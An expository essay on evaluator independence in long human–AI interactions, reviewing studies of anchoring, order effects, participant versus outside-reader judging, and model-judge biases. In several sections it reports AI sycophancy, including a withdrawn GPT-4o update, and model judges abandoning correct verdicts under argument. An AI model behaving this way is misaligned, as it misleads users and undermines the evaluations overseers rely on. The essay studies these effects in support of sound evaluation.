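# Keeping human evaluators independent during long interactions with AI models

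## What independence means and how a long interaction removes it

In human evaluation of AI models, people judge what a model produces, including whether an answer is true, whether advice is safe and how well the model does a job. Developers use these judgements to train models and to decide when to release them, and outsiders use them to decide how far to trust a model. Much of this work involves single questions and answers, but some evaluators judge a model after hours or weeks of talking and working with it. By then they have formed opinions about the model, got used to its manner and told it a good deal about themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of their verdict comes from the output they are judging.

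Suppose a tenant asks a language model whether they can leave their flat early, and the model replies that two months' notice is enough. The lease allows this only after the first year, a condition the reply omits. An evaluator who has never used the model reads the lease, notices the omission and gives the answer two points out of five. Another evaluator is sixty turns into a conversation with the same model about the same lease. Everything they have checked so far has been right, so they skim the answer and give it four.

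Both evaluators graded the same text, so something else must explain the two-point difference between their grades. One possible explanation is harmless. If the tenant mentioned at turn 12 that they have lived in the flat for three years, the missing condition does not matter, and the newcomer marked the answer down because they lacked that fact. Showing the newcomer turn 12 would remove that part of the difference. If the sixty-turn evaluator still grades the answer a point higher because they trust the model, that point is a failure of independence.

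### A definition

An evaluator is a person who judges the quality, truth, safety or capability of a model's outputs. Evaluator independence is the condition that, for a given output in its needed context, the judgement does not vary with the evaluator's prior frame or interaction history. The prior frame is what the evaluator believes, expects or has heard about the model before judging it. The interaction history is everything the evaluator and the model have exchanged before the output now under judgement. Write J for the judgement, O for the output together with its needed context, F for the prior frame and H for the interaction history, leaving out whatever part of it O already contains. Independence then means

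$$P(J \mid O, F, H) = P(J \mid O)$$

The formula means that once O is fixed, knowing F and H does not further help predict the grade. It uses probabilities because people are noisy. The same person may give a three on Monday and a four on Tuesday for no reason, and this kind of noise does not break independence. Expertise does not break it either, because F covers beliefs about the model, and a lawyer's knowledge of leases is not such a belief. The definition does not require evaluators to judge from no standpoint, so it leaves open the older philosophical question of whether anyone can.

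O must include enough context for the evaluator to do the job. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that judging an interaction often requires sensitivity to its context and the user's goals. But if O contains the whole history, the definition becomes empty, because there is no history outside O for a judgement to depend on.

Forensic science has a usable rule for deciding which information is relevant to a judgment. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, a statement of principle from a US advisory body, counts information as relevant to an examiner's task if it helps them assess how probable the physical evidence would be if a proposition were true, or if it were false. A fingerprint examiner may need to know what surface a print came from, because a curved surface distorts it. The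 suspect's confession is not relevant. It makes guilt more likely, but it has no bearing on how closely the print should match the suspect's if the suspect left it, or if someone else did. In the lease example, turn 12 belongs in O, because whether the omission is an error depends on how long the tenant has lived there. The model's run of good replies belongs in H, because it is a reason to expect a good answer but does not change what this answer leaves out.

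Independence in this sense can be tested directly by holding O fixed, varying F or H at random, and checking whether the grades change. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, ran this test on model judges, which are language models that grade outputs in place of a person. Eight models scored twenty fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts carried no extra information, some carried a note that the text was a revision, and some carried that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score drawn at random from below 4. If the judges were independent, their average scores would be the same in all three conditions. For seven of the eight models, the note with the earlier score lowered the average compared with no note, by amounts ranging from less than 0.03 points to 0.71.

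A test of averages can disprove independence but not prove it, because individual grades can move in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. When the evaluators are people, the same design also needs different evaluators for each condition, or enough time between conditions for them to forget the text.

### What independence is not

Independence is not the same as accuracy, since an evaluator who gives every output three out of five is perfectly independent but useless. An evaluator can sometimes become more accurate by giving up independence. If a model is right nine times out of ten, someone who leans towards "correct" whenever they are unsure will probably make fewer mistakes than someone who ignores the model's track record. Kaye (2015) rejects this objection to the Commission's rule in *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests*, partly because a judge or jury who receives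 a mixture of scientific and other information cannot tell how much weight the scientific part deserves.

Suppose a model's reputation puts the odds at 4 to 1 that an answer is correct, but the answer has features that are twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones. The combined odds are 4 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favour of correct, so an evaluator who uses both will report "probably correct". If a manager mistakes that 2 to 1 for a judgment based on the answer alone and multiplies it by the reputation odds again, the result is 8 to 1. The manager has then counted the reputation twice and can't see that the evidence from the answer itself suggested it was wrong.

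Independence is also different from agreement. Two people may agree because both read the same enthusiastic review, and two independent people may disagree because they hold different standards. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators graded chatbot answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. A manager put each question in a fresh session, so the evaluators had no conversation with the model behind them. When they scored the relevance of one answer about a travel schedule, one evaluator gave the lowest score, another a middling one and the third the highest. In another case, a chatbot correctly stated that a UNESCO charter named in the question did not exist, but then listed changes by UNESCO in the field anyway. The researchers judged the list speculative and misleading, but none of the three evaluators objected to it. The study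 is very small, but it shows that hiding the model's name and removing the conversation does not guarantee agreement or accuracy.

A developer's employee who grades unlabelled outputs from conversations they took no part in can be independent in the sense used here, while an unpaid outsider may not be after a month with the model as a daily companion. In auditing, "independent" usually means having no financial tie to the company under examination. Financial ties matter for other reasons, and a salary or shareholding may well influence a person's prior frame.

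### How independence fails

Independence can fail because the evaluator arrives with a belief, because the evaluator changes during the session, or because the model changes its outputs to suit the evaluator.

What evaluators already believe about a model can bias them before they ask the first question. The Commission cites experiments in which fingerprint examiners were less likely to report a match after hearing that the suspect had a solid alibi. It adds that such influence can be unconscious, so honest and committed experts cannot detect it in themselves. An evaluator who has heard that a new model is brilliant or dangerous is exposed to the same kind of influence.

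Evaluators can also change during a session without any such belief. They tire, and they come to trust the model or lose patience with it. Grading also changes the criteria that people grade by. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes this effect, called criteria drift, as "a dependent, rather than independent assessment of quality". Repetition contributes too. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who asked language models for advice daily over five days, and traced several of the changes in how people and models interacted mainly to repeated exposure rather than to the model's personalisation.

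This undermines consistent grading, a basic rule of measurement. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls for the same criteria, rubrics and graders throughout, so that a comparison picks up differences between outputs rather than differences in how they were judged. That guidance covers automated grading, where an evaluator can keep the grading program fixed, but a person may judge differently at turn sixty than at turn one.

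Three well-known effects account for part of what happens to evaluators, whether the cause lies in F or in H.

Anchoring is the tendency to judge closer to a value or answer seen earlier. People asked what a used bicycle is worth will tend to name a higher figure if they first saw it marked at £300 than if they saw it marked at £120. For an evaluator, the anchor may be a colleague's score or a benchmark result they read that morning.

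A framing effect occurs when the way something is presented changes how people judge it. A bus that runs on time four days out of five sounds more tolerable than one that is late once every working week, though both descriptions fit the same bus. Labelling an output "revised answer" can similarly change how an evaluator judges it.

An order effect is a change in how someone judges an item because of its position in a sequence. For example, an ordinary singer sounds better after a bad one. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark for such biases in language models, gives the example of a preference between two products that flips depending on which is listed first. In a long session, earlier answers can affect how the evaluator judges every answer after the first.

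When the model adapts to the evaluator, it changes the output before anyone judges it. The best-known form of this is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes open agreement and flattery from "perspective sycophancy", in which the model takes on the user's viewpoint without necessarily endorsing it. Evaluators will probably find perspective sycophancy harder to notice, since an account written from one's own viewpoint tends to look fair.

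### Why the output is partly the evaluator's product

A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, half of which the evaluator wrote. The other half is the model's earlier replies to the evaluator. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports that individual earlier replies could help, harm or barely affect later results, and that the most recent replies did not consistently matter most. According to *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), sycophancy typically appears only after the user has explicitly expressed a stance, interpretation or emotion, and most people will do so over sixty turns.

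To measure this effect, Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of conversation from each of 38 students, about 90 queries per person, and had five models give personal advice with and without that material. A profile summarising the user raised agreement sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Because the effect varies between models, an evaluator cannot assume that it is present or absent.

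Strictly, adaptation leaves the formula for independence intact. The formula concerns the judgement of a given O, and here the trouble lies in which O turns up. For an evaluator who satisfies independence perfectly, the average grade over a session is still

$$E[J \mid F, H] = \sum_{o} E[J \mid O = o]\; P(O = o \mid F, H)$$

The first factor in the sum is the fair grade for each possible output. The second is the chance of getting that output, which depends on the evaluator. F affects this chance through the choice of questions, since someone who expects bad arithmetic will ask for more arithmetic. H affects it through everything already said in the conversation. In the lease example, suppose the tenant had written at turn 20 that they were desperate to leave and sure that they could. The model might then have dropped the first-year condition to please them, while a newcomer asking the same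 question in a fresh conversation might have received an answer that included it. An outside reader who grades the conversation afterwards does not share the evaluator's trust in the model, but still grades outputs that the evaluator prompted.

### Dependence that informs and dependence that distorts

Evaluators can benefit from knowing about the model, so some dependence on H is useful. Suppose the sixty-turn evaluator has twice caught the model inventing clause numbers. They now look up every clause number, and at turn 61 they find a false one that the newcomer misses. But dependence on H can also distort judgement, as when an evaluator stops looking things up after a long run of correct answers.

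One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the evaluator can write the lesson down for a newcomer to use. A newcomer can follow the instruction "Check the clause numbers against the lease", and once both evaluators have it, their grades should converge. In the notation, a piece of H has moved into the shared criteria. "This model is usually reliable" gives the newcomer nothing to check. The test is imperfect because some expertise is hard to put into words, but it is more dependable than asking evaluators whether their experience has biased them, since people cannot detect such influence in themselves.

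The same knowledge can both help and bias an evaluator. An evaluator who knows about the invented clause numbers may mark down a genuine one without looking it up. Kaye describes a parallel problem in forensics, where information can be relevant to the task but carry a serious risk of bias, and notes that the Commission took no view on it. Earlier scores can also help or mislead. Those in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues were random, so they could only mislead, but the same researchers cite work on human raters in which seeing earlier scores helped calibration when individual ratings were noisy.

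### Who evaluates in practice

The people who judge models differ in how much F and H they have. Paid annotators grade or compare outputs in bulk, often from short exchanges, so they have little history with any one conversation but have already seen many other outputs. Users judge in passing, with a thumbs-up or a complaint, and some have been talking with the model for months. Expert testers include red teams, whose job is to make a model misbehave and who so start out expecting that it can. A developer's staff usually know which version they are using and what it was meant to improve.

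OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses several of these groups when releasing models. Staff experts spend significant time with each new model in what are informally called "vibe checks", internal and external red teams test the riskier models, and a small number of users try the new model in A/B tests, which compare two versions in ordinary use. OpenAI published the account after withdrawing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered and validated people too readily. Among other changes, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. It initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Some users' ratings had therefore helped shape the responses everyone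 else received, including people using the model for the first time.

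## Choosing who judges: the participant, an outside reader or another model

A participant evaluator grades a conversation they took part in. An outside reader grades one they only read afterwards, and a model judge does the same in place of a person. The right choice depends on whether the evaluation is about the user's experience or about a property of the output, such as its truth or safety. Concern for independence alone would seem to favor an outside reader, because they have no interaction history with the model.

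In the example of the tenant and the lease, only the tenant knows whether the conversation felt clear, patient and worth the time. A developer asking about that is partly trying to measure the effect of the tenant's sixty turns of history, so it is not an error for the grade to depend on them. If the developer wants to know whether two months' notice is enough, the answer is in the lease, and the trust the tenant has built up over those turns makes them a less reliable judge. That question calls for an outside reader who knows leases.

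The outside reader does not know what the tenant meant by a vague question, or whether the tenant understood the reply. The participant knows both, but each conversation usually has only one participant, so nobody can compare their grade with a second participant's or average out the effect of a bad mood. Ten outside readers can grade the same transcript, which allows both.

Some evaluations need both the participant and an outside reader. If a model advises someone on a dose of medicine, a pharmacist can judge whether the dose was right, but only the user can report what they took the reply to mean. Asking these as two separate questions is probably better than asking one person for an overall safety grade. The same applies when the judges are a developer's own staff, who may have such a long history with the model that they are in effect participants even when they read someone else's transcript.

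### What readers of a transcript miss

Asking outside readers to rate conversations that participants have already rated can show how much the readers miss. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, did this with four chatbots for empathetic conversation. The participants' ratings came from an existing collection of 1,920 dialogues. Each participant had acted out an assigned emotion and situation with a chatbot over six turns, then rated the chatbot on qualities such as politeness and empathy and given it an overall score on a three-point scale. The researchers recruited 441 online workers to read dialogues from the collection and rate them in the same way, with three readers for each dialogue.

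The readers' scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the participants' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The readers also hardly agreed with each other. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.05 for politeness and 0.11 for the overall score. Some patterns in the participants' ratings did not appear in the readers' ratings. For example, participants rated the chatbots differently in happy and unhappy situations, but the readers' ratings showed no significant difference.

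The disagreement among readers affects how to interpret the 0.32, because noisy scores cannot correlate strongly with anything. As a rough calculation, treat 0.11 as the correlation between two readers' overall scores, and assume that the comparison used the average of three. The reliability of that average is then

$$\frac{3 \times 0.11}{1 + 2 \times 0.11} \approx 0.27$$

and its correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of 0.27, or about 0.52. Dividing 0.32 by 0.52 gives roughly 0.6, which is the correlation one might expect from a very large crowd of readers. So a good part of the shortfall was probably noise, which more readers would reduce. The rest reflects either things that no reader could see or noise in the participants' own ratings.

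This also helps explain a surprising result in the same study. Given the same dialogues and detailed instructions, GPT-4 reached a rank correlation of 0.58 with the participants, well above the human readers' correlation and close to the estimate for the very large crowd. GPT-4 may simply have been more consistent than three online workers, without any special insight into how participants felt.

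Readers did better at judging chatbots than at judging single dialogues. Svikhnushina and Pu found a correlation of 0.97 between readers' and participants' average scores for the chatbots, but the correlation between the two groups' rankings was only 0.61 and not statistically significant. This can happen when one system scores very differently from the rest, and the readers' scores separated only one of the four chatbots from the others. Readers may therefore be reliable enough to tell a poor system from a decent one, but not to choose between two decent ones.

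Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, found a similar gap in more practical conversations. Over 45 days, 51 people at a university asked their own questions of a search assistant played by another person, who looked things up and replied as an AI system might. The users graded each reply and each whole conversation from 0 to 4. Nine outside annotators, in groups of three, then read conversations from start to finish and graded them as well, putting themselves in the user's place as far as they could.

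When all three annotators gave a conversation the same grade, the user had given that grade 62% of the time. The figure rises to 91% if "satisfied" and "highly satisfied" count as one grade, since people seem to draw that line in different places. When the annotators split two to one, the user's grade matched the outvoted annotator's in 22% to 37% of conversations, depending on which grades the researchers merged. In those conversations, the usual practice of taking the majority grade would have discarded the only one that matched the user's.

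Chu and colleagues asked the annotators to reconsider the items they had disagreed on, first alone and then after seeing one another's grades. With the top two grades merged, agreement on whole conversations rose from 0.12 to 0.48 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but the share of grades that matched the user's rose only from 62% to 64%. A joint discussion then raised the annotators' agreement to 0.99, but their grades still matched the user's less than two thirds of the time. High agreement among outside readers is therefore weak evidence that they know what the user felt.

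The researchers also looked at 33 conversations in which the user and the annotators were at least two grades apart, and in 29 of them the user gave the lower grade. The most common complaint was that replies were too short to be useful, though a few users found them too long. Two said that the assistant had been slow, which is hard to notice in a transcript. These cases suggest that participants are not always too generous, but these users had no long relationship with the assistant that might have made them so.

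### When a transcript is enough

In a Turing test, a person chats by text with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, ran the test live with 111 students, who completed 616 games of up to five minutes. Another 50 people from the same population then each read 50 of the transcripts and gave their own verdicts. The live interrogators were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.387).

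An earlier experiment by the same team found a 16-point gap between interrogators and readers, but the two groups came from different populations. Some of that gap may have reflected differences between the populations rather than the effect of taking part in the conversation. Researchers who compare participants with outside readers should recruit both from the same population so that they can separate these effects.

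Taking part may still make a difference, despite the new result. Judging from the reported test statistic, the data would also fit a true advantage of about ten points for the live interrogators. They were somewhat better than the readers at recognising machines, at 60% against 53%. Still, it is striking that their advantage was not larger, since they could choose their own questions and see how long each answer took.

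This can be true alongside the findings on chatbots and search, though it seems to contradict them, because the judges were asked different kinds of question. Whether the hidden partner was a machine is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on how anyone felt about the chat, and nearly all the evidence is in the text. For satisfaction, the user's own answer is the only correct one, and a reader can only guess at it from what the user happened to type.

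The studies also measure success differently. Rathi and colleagues compared how often each group was right, while the other two studies compared ratings one conversation at a time. The Turing test looks less reassuring by the second measure, because a reader gave the same verdict as the live interrogator only 68% of the time. Some of that agreement was luck, since there were only two possible verdicts. The two groups made mistakes at about the same rate, but often on different transcripts. That disagreement is acceptable if an evaluator wants an overall error rate, but not if they have to decide about a particular conversation.

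In *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested bots that try to calm heated arguments. Each participant took over the role of a Reddit user who had posted a controversial comment, exchanged three turns with a bot, and then answered four questions. Two were about whether the bot's feedback had been specific and fair, and two were about whether the bot had made the participant more cooperative and more respectful. Four other people then read each conversation and answered the same questions.

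Readers and participants gave similar ratings for specificity and fairness, but readers rated all the GPT-based bots significantly lower on cooperation and respect. We would expect this if readers can see what a bot wrote but not how it affected the participant. Cho and colleagues conclude that outside readers cannot accurately judge how effective such bots are. That may be right, but participants may also have overestimated how much a polite bot had changed them, since nobody observed how they behaved in their next argument. To learn whether a model changes people's behavior, it is better to observe that behavior than to rely on either group's ratings.

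All of these conversations were short. The search conversations averaged about eight turns, and a Turing game lasted five minutes at most. Over weeks of use, participants experience more that an outside reader cannot see, so they probably become even more necessary as judges of their own experience. They also build up more trust that the reader does not share, which probably makes them even less suitable for judging whether what the model says is true.

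Long interactions are also harder for the participant to remember. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021) compared users' ratings of a spoken chatbot with those of outside annotators across 687 conversations averaging about twelve turns. The annotators marked whether each reply had a problem and then rated the whole conversation. Their marks for single replies tracked their own overall ratings reasonably well, but not the users' ratings. The researchers point out that annotators could reread the conversation, while users may have forgotten what happened earlier.

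It is unclear which part of a conversation an overall rating reflects most. Ghazarian and colleagues found that later turns counted for more, but Chu and colleagues could best predict users' overall satisfaction by giving more weight to the early turns. One possible reason for the difference is that typed messages stay on the screen, unlike spoken ones. A single rating at the end of a week will reflect some unknown part of that week, so it is safer to ask for ratings throughout the week.

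### How much of the conversation a reader should see

An evaluator who chooses an outside reader has to decide how much of the conversation to show them. A reader who sees too little may mark down an answer about a lease because they don't know how long the tenant has lived there. But if they read sixty turns of the tenant's thanks and reassurance, they may start to share some of the tenant's trust in the model.

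In *Context Does Matter* (2024), crowd workers graded replies from task-oriented dialogues, where the user is trying to get something done. They rated relevance and usefulness after seeing no earlier turns, three or seven. They agreed moderately well on relevance even with no earlier turns. A focused stretch of context improved their agreement on usefulness, but the complete dialogue could make that judgement more complicated or ambiguous.

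It makes sense that judging usefulness takes more context than judging relevance. Suppose someone asks about evening trains and the model replies that the 19:40 has seats. Anyone can see that the reply is relevant. But if the person said two turns earlier that they have to arrive by seven, the reply is useless, and a reader who sees only the last exchange can't know that.

The amount of context changed the workers' grades as well as how much they agreed with each other. So if two teams show their readers different amounts of conversation, their scores may differ because of that and not because of the models. Anyone who publishes such scores should report how much of the conversation the readers saw.

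Agreement among readers is also a poor guide to how much of the conversation they need to see. Ten readers who have not seen turn 12 of the lease conversation will agree that the answer is wrong, because they all lack the same fact. A fixed window of recent turns would not have helped, since at turn 60 neither the last three turns nor the last seven include turn 12.

When the reader is judging whether an output is true, it is better to choose which turns to show by their content, much as in the forensic rule about relevant information. The reader should get the question, the output, the lease, and anything the tenant said, however early, that changes what a correct answer would be. The tenant's praise for earlier answers can be left out. Whoever selects the turns has some influence over the verdict, so preferably someone other than the participant should do it.

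For other questions, the reader needs to see the whole conversation. A model may contradict at turn fifty what it wrote at turn five, or gradually give in to a user who keeps asking for something dangerous, and no single reply will show this. Even then, it helps to have the reader grade each reply. In the search study, the annotators had read each conversation in full, and their first grades matched the user's 68% of the time for single replies and 62% for whole conversations when the top two grades were merged.

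### Whether a model judge is independent

A model judge does not get tired, has no personal stake in the result, and can grade thousands of transcripts in the time a person takes to read a few. These advantages don't guarantee that it is independent, but evaluators can test its independence the same way they would test a person's.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested the common practice of having a model judge many items in one conversation to save money. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each model judged each item both alone and after a history of 5 to 50 earlier items with their verdicts. The verdicts in these histories were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

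Over 84,088 calls, the average shift was −0.17 standard deviations (d), which means the history moved the probability of an answer by about five percentage points. The shift was larger, at −0.36, for items on which a model had been very uncertain when it saw them alone. The model's most frequent answer changed in 15.3% of combinations of model, item and history. Some of those answers would have changed on a rerun anyway, because the models answered with some randomness, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on how often the history changed the answer.

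Keeping batches short does not seem to solve the problem, since five earlier items had about the same effect as fifty. Evenly split histories also shifted the verdicts, and most of this shift seems to come from the earlier verdicts rather than the length of the conversation. When Temkit replaced the evenly split judgements with fifty general-knowledge questions, the average shift in probability fell from 0.30 to 0.05 for one model and from 0.45 to 0.18 for another.

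The direction of the shift is less certain than its size. Temkit describes it as a pull towards "no", but under the paper's formula, a negative score after a mostly-"no" history means that the model answered "no" less often than before. A follow-up on code review measured the probability of the first word of the answer in two small models, and every kind of history made "yes" more likely. Correcting for the effect by adding a few points back would therefore be unwise.

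Earlier verdicts can also reach a judge without any conversation, if someone includes them in the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues added a note giving a random low score, which lowered most of their judges' grades. They attempted 192,000 evaluations, of which 185,271 gave a usable score, but they used only twenty texts. The averages for those texts are therefore precise, but it is much less certain how far they apply to other texts.

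The effect was large enough to change decisions. With a pass mark of 4 out of 5, the note cut the pass rate by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 14 for GPT-4.1. The pass rate did not clearly change for two other models. In a detailed test of GPT-4.1 on one text, most of the change came from the presence of the note, and it made little difference whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9.

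Kapetanovic and colleagues then studied a company's system for checking whether marketing messages followed the rules, using correct labels supplied by people. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that an older classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them when it saw only the message, and 11.3% when the prompt also contained the old label. The researchers also attached wrong labels to 219 messages that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167. Companies often add a second judge to catch the first one's mistakes, but this works less well if the second judge can see the first one's decision.

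Telling the judge to ignore the earlier result had mixed success. With a written warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages no longer fell on average. In a separate test on one summary, the warning did not reduce the drop in score, which was 0.46 points with it and 0.43 without. Instructing the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is safer than asking the judge to disregard it.

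A model judge may also change its verdict when someone argues against it. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs. Repeating the question changed 1% of verdicts, and neutrally inviting the judge to reconsider changed none. Arguing for the answer the judge had rejected changed 49%.

A judge should give way to a good argument, so it matters which verdicts changed. Where people's preferences were available for comparison, the judges, when challenged, dropped 54% of the verdicts that had gone against those preferences and 45% of those that had matched them. Because most of the first verdicts had matched, most of the changes reduced agreement with people.

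In a second version, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's first verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, no doubt partly because about half the challenges now supported the judge's original decision. Changes towards and away from the favoured answer roughly cancelled out, so the pressure seems to have made verdicts less stable without reliably moving them towards that answer. A developer who disputes only the low scores and keeps the judge's final verdict each time will still end up with flattering results.

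The models in these studies are older than today's strongest models, and newer ones may do better. Temkit found that GPT-5.2 shifted half as much as the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano. But in limited data, the larger of two Gemini models shifted more than the smaller one, so scale may not solve the problem.

### What a fresh context repairs

Temkit mainly recommends judging each item in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains only the instructions and the item, so that earlier items cannot influence the judge. This costs more. For those who cannot afford it throughout, Temkit suggests using fresh contexts for the items on which the judge is uncertain, and otherwise mixing likely passes with likely failures.

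The evidence for mixing good and bad items is weaker than it looks. In one of Temkit's tests, three models judged a batch that began with clearly good items and ended with clearly bad ones, and the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit attributes this to drift caused by the order, but an unbiased judge would also answer "no" more often as the items got worse. Mixing is still sensible because it at least keeps the order from correlating with quality.

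A fresh context does not protect a judge from what the evaluator puts into it. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, every evaluation was a separate call, but the earlier score was in the prompt and still influenced the judge. A fresh context also does not protect the verdict from later arguments, so the evaluator has to record the first verdict and end the conversation there. If someone finds a real mistake, they can correct the instructions and run every item again, including the ones whose scores they liked.

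It also leaves the judge's own biases in place. Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the Turing test transcripts, each in a separate session. It was right 49% of the time, well below both groups of people. It judged 81% of the hidden partners to be human, so it recognised 92% of the humans but only 25% of the machines. Averaging repeated runs would not have helped much, because each run would have the same bias. GPT-4o was also less accurate on longer transcripts, so a model judge may do poorly on very long conversations.

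The same kind of model can judge well on one task and badly on another. GPT-4's ratings of empathetic chatbots were closer to participants' own ratings than human readers' were. In the moderation study, its ratings correlated with people's but were too high for the weakest bots and unreliable when the bots differed little. The only way to find out how well a model judges on a new task is to have people grade a sample of the same items. Those people should not see the model's grades first, or they no longer provide a separate check.

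Finally, a fresh context does not change the transcript. If the tenant spent sixty turns telling the model how reliable it was, a model judge that receives the whole conversation also receives those statements. Like any outside reader, it still grades replies that this tenant prompted.

Many evaluations have more than one of the purposes below, and then need more than one judge.

| Purpose | Judge | Context shown | Main risk |
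|---|---|---|---|
| How the conversation felt to the user | Participant, asked at intervals | The conversation as they lived it | Forgetting, and no second participant to compare with |
| Whether the model changed what the user does | Participant, plus a record of their later behaviour | The conversation as they lived it | The user feels changed but acts as before |
| Whether one reply is true | Outside reader who knows the subject | The question, the reply, the source, and any fact that alters the correct answer | A missing fact that makes a right answer look wrong |
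| Whether one reply is useful | Outside reader | The user's goal and the earlier turns that bear on it | The reader misjudges what the user wanted |
| Whether the model stays safe and consistent over a long conversation | Outside reader, grading reply by reply | The whole conversation | Fatigue, and taking on the user's trust in the model |
| Comparing versions over thousands of items | Model judge, with people grading a sample | One item per fresh context, without earlier scores | The same bias in every grade |

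## Limiting what evaluators believe and see before they judge

Before seeing the first output, an evaluator usually knows which model they are judging and has read some instructions. They may also have seen a scored example, a colleague's grade, or an answer an AI suggested. The organiser can withhold some of this information and randomly vary other parts to measure their effect. For the rest, the organiser can only record what each evaluator knew.

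### The model's name and reputation

*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) offered people a choice between two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and one with three, though both ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini. Of the 173 participants who also saw an energy label, which gave them a reason to pick the three-star version, 68 picked it. Their median satisfaction was 5.33, compared with 6.00 for those who picked the five-star version, and they also rated the quality lower. The stars may not explain the whole gap, because participants chose their own chatbot and people who choose the greener option may be stricter raters.

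People's expectations of a system don't always affect their judgments after they use it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected to do better at a pointing task when they believed an AI was helping them, but their ratings afterwards showed no difference. The sample was small, and the result may also depend on the task, since people can feel how well they are moving a mouse but not whether a paragraph about contract law is right.

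In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) randomly assigned 556 people to judge pairs of short passages with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Each pair had one passage by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and one by GPT-4, and people chose which better matched a given style. They chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Correct labels turned a modest preference for GPT-4 into no clear preference. The difference between correct and swapped labels was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 points for thirteen language models judging the same pairs.

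*Know Your Author* (2026), a preregistered study of short fiction, found that authorship labels had no reliable effect on ratings. Stories labelled as human work averaged 4.72, stories labelled as AI work 4.52, and unlabelled stories 4.37. The test statistics imply only about 250 readers across the three groups, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. Each reader saw a single label, while Haverals and Martin showed both labels side by side, which probably made the labels harder to ignore.

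These labels distinguish people from machines, and the names of two AI models may influence evaluators more or less. Organisers can withhold the names without knowing which, because doing so takes almost no effort. They can replace names with codes, and should draw new codes for each batch, because evaluators who have seen a week of good answers from "Model K" will come to expect them. If evaluators have to know the model, as when staff test a product they helped to build, the organiser can only record what they knew and expected.

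### What the instructions say about reliability

Evaluators can't judge without instructions, so the organiser has to control what the instructions include. Even a fair sentence about the model's record gives evaluators expectations.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people in this position. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions each over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated the probability of each, then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about twenty minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. The researchers told everyone that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the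 questions.

The model's answers and the research helped overall. People in the control group roughly tripled the odds they assigned to the correct answer between their first and last estimates. But their final accuracy was 74%, about what they would have scored by copying the model's answer every time.

On questions that the model got wrong, participants were on average more confident in its answer after twenty minutes of checking than before. If they had found informative evidence and weighed it well, their confidence in those answers should have fallen. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as support for its answer. The evidence may be partly to blame, though, because a model is probably more likely to fail on questions where the material a layperson can easily find is also misleading.

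Every participant read the same sentence about reliability, so the experiment can't show how much of their deference came from it. An organiser could measure this by showing the sentence to only a random half of the evaluators.

Recchia and colleagues also tested some simple remedies. They gave half of the 106 participants research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The questions did not help. The group reached 73% accuracy, which was not a statistically significant difference from 74%. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions written for the model's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

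Having people read arguments for both possible answers before they talk to the model worked slightly better. In the extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment in which 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read such arguments, written by the model. Over the conversation, their odds on the model's preferred answer rose about threefold, compared with about fivefold for the others. Those who read the arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although this result came from an exploratory analysis.

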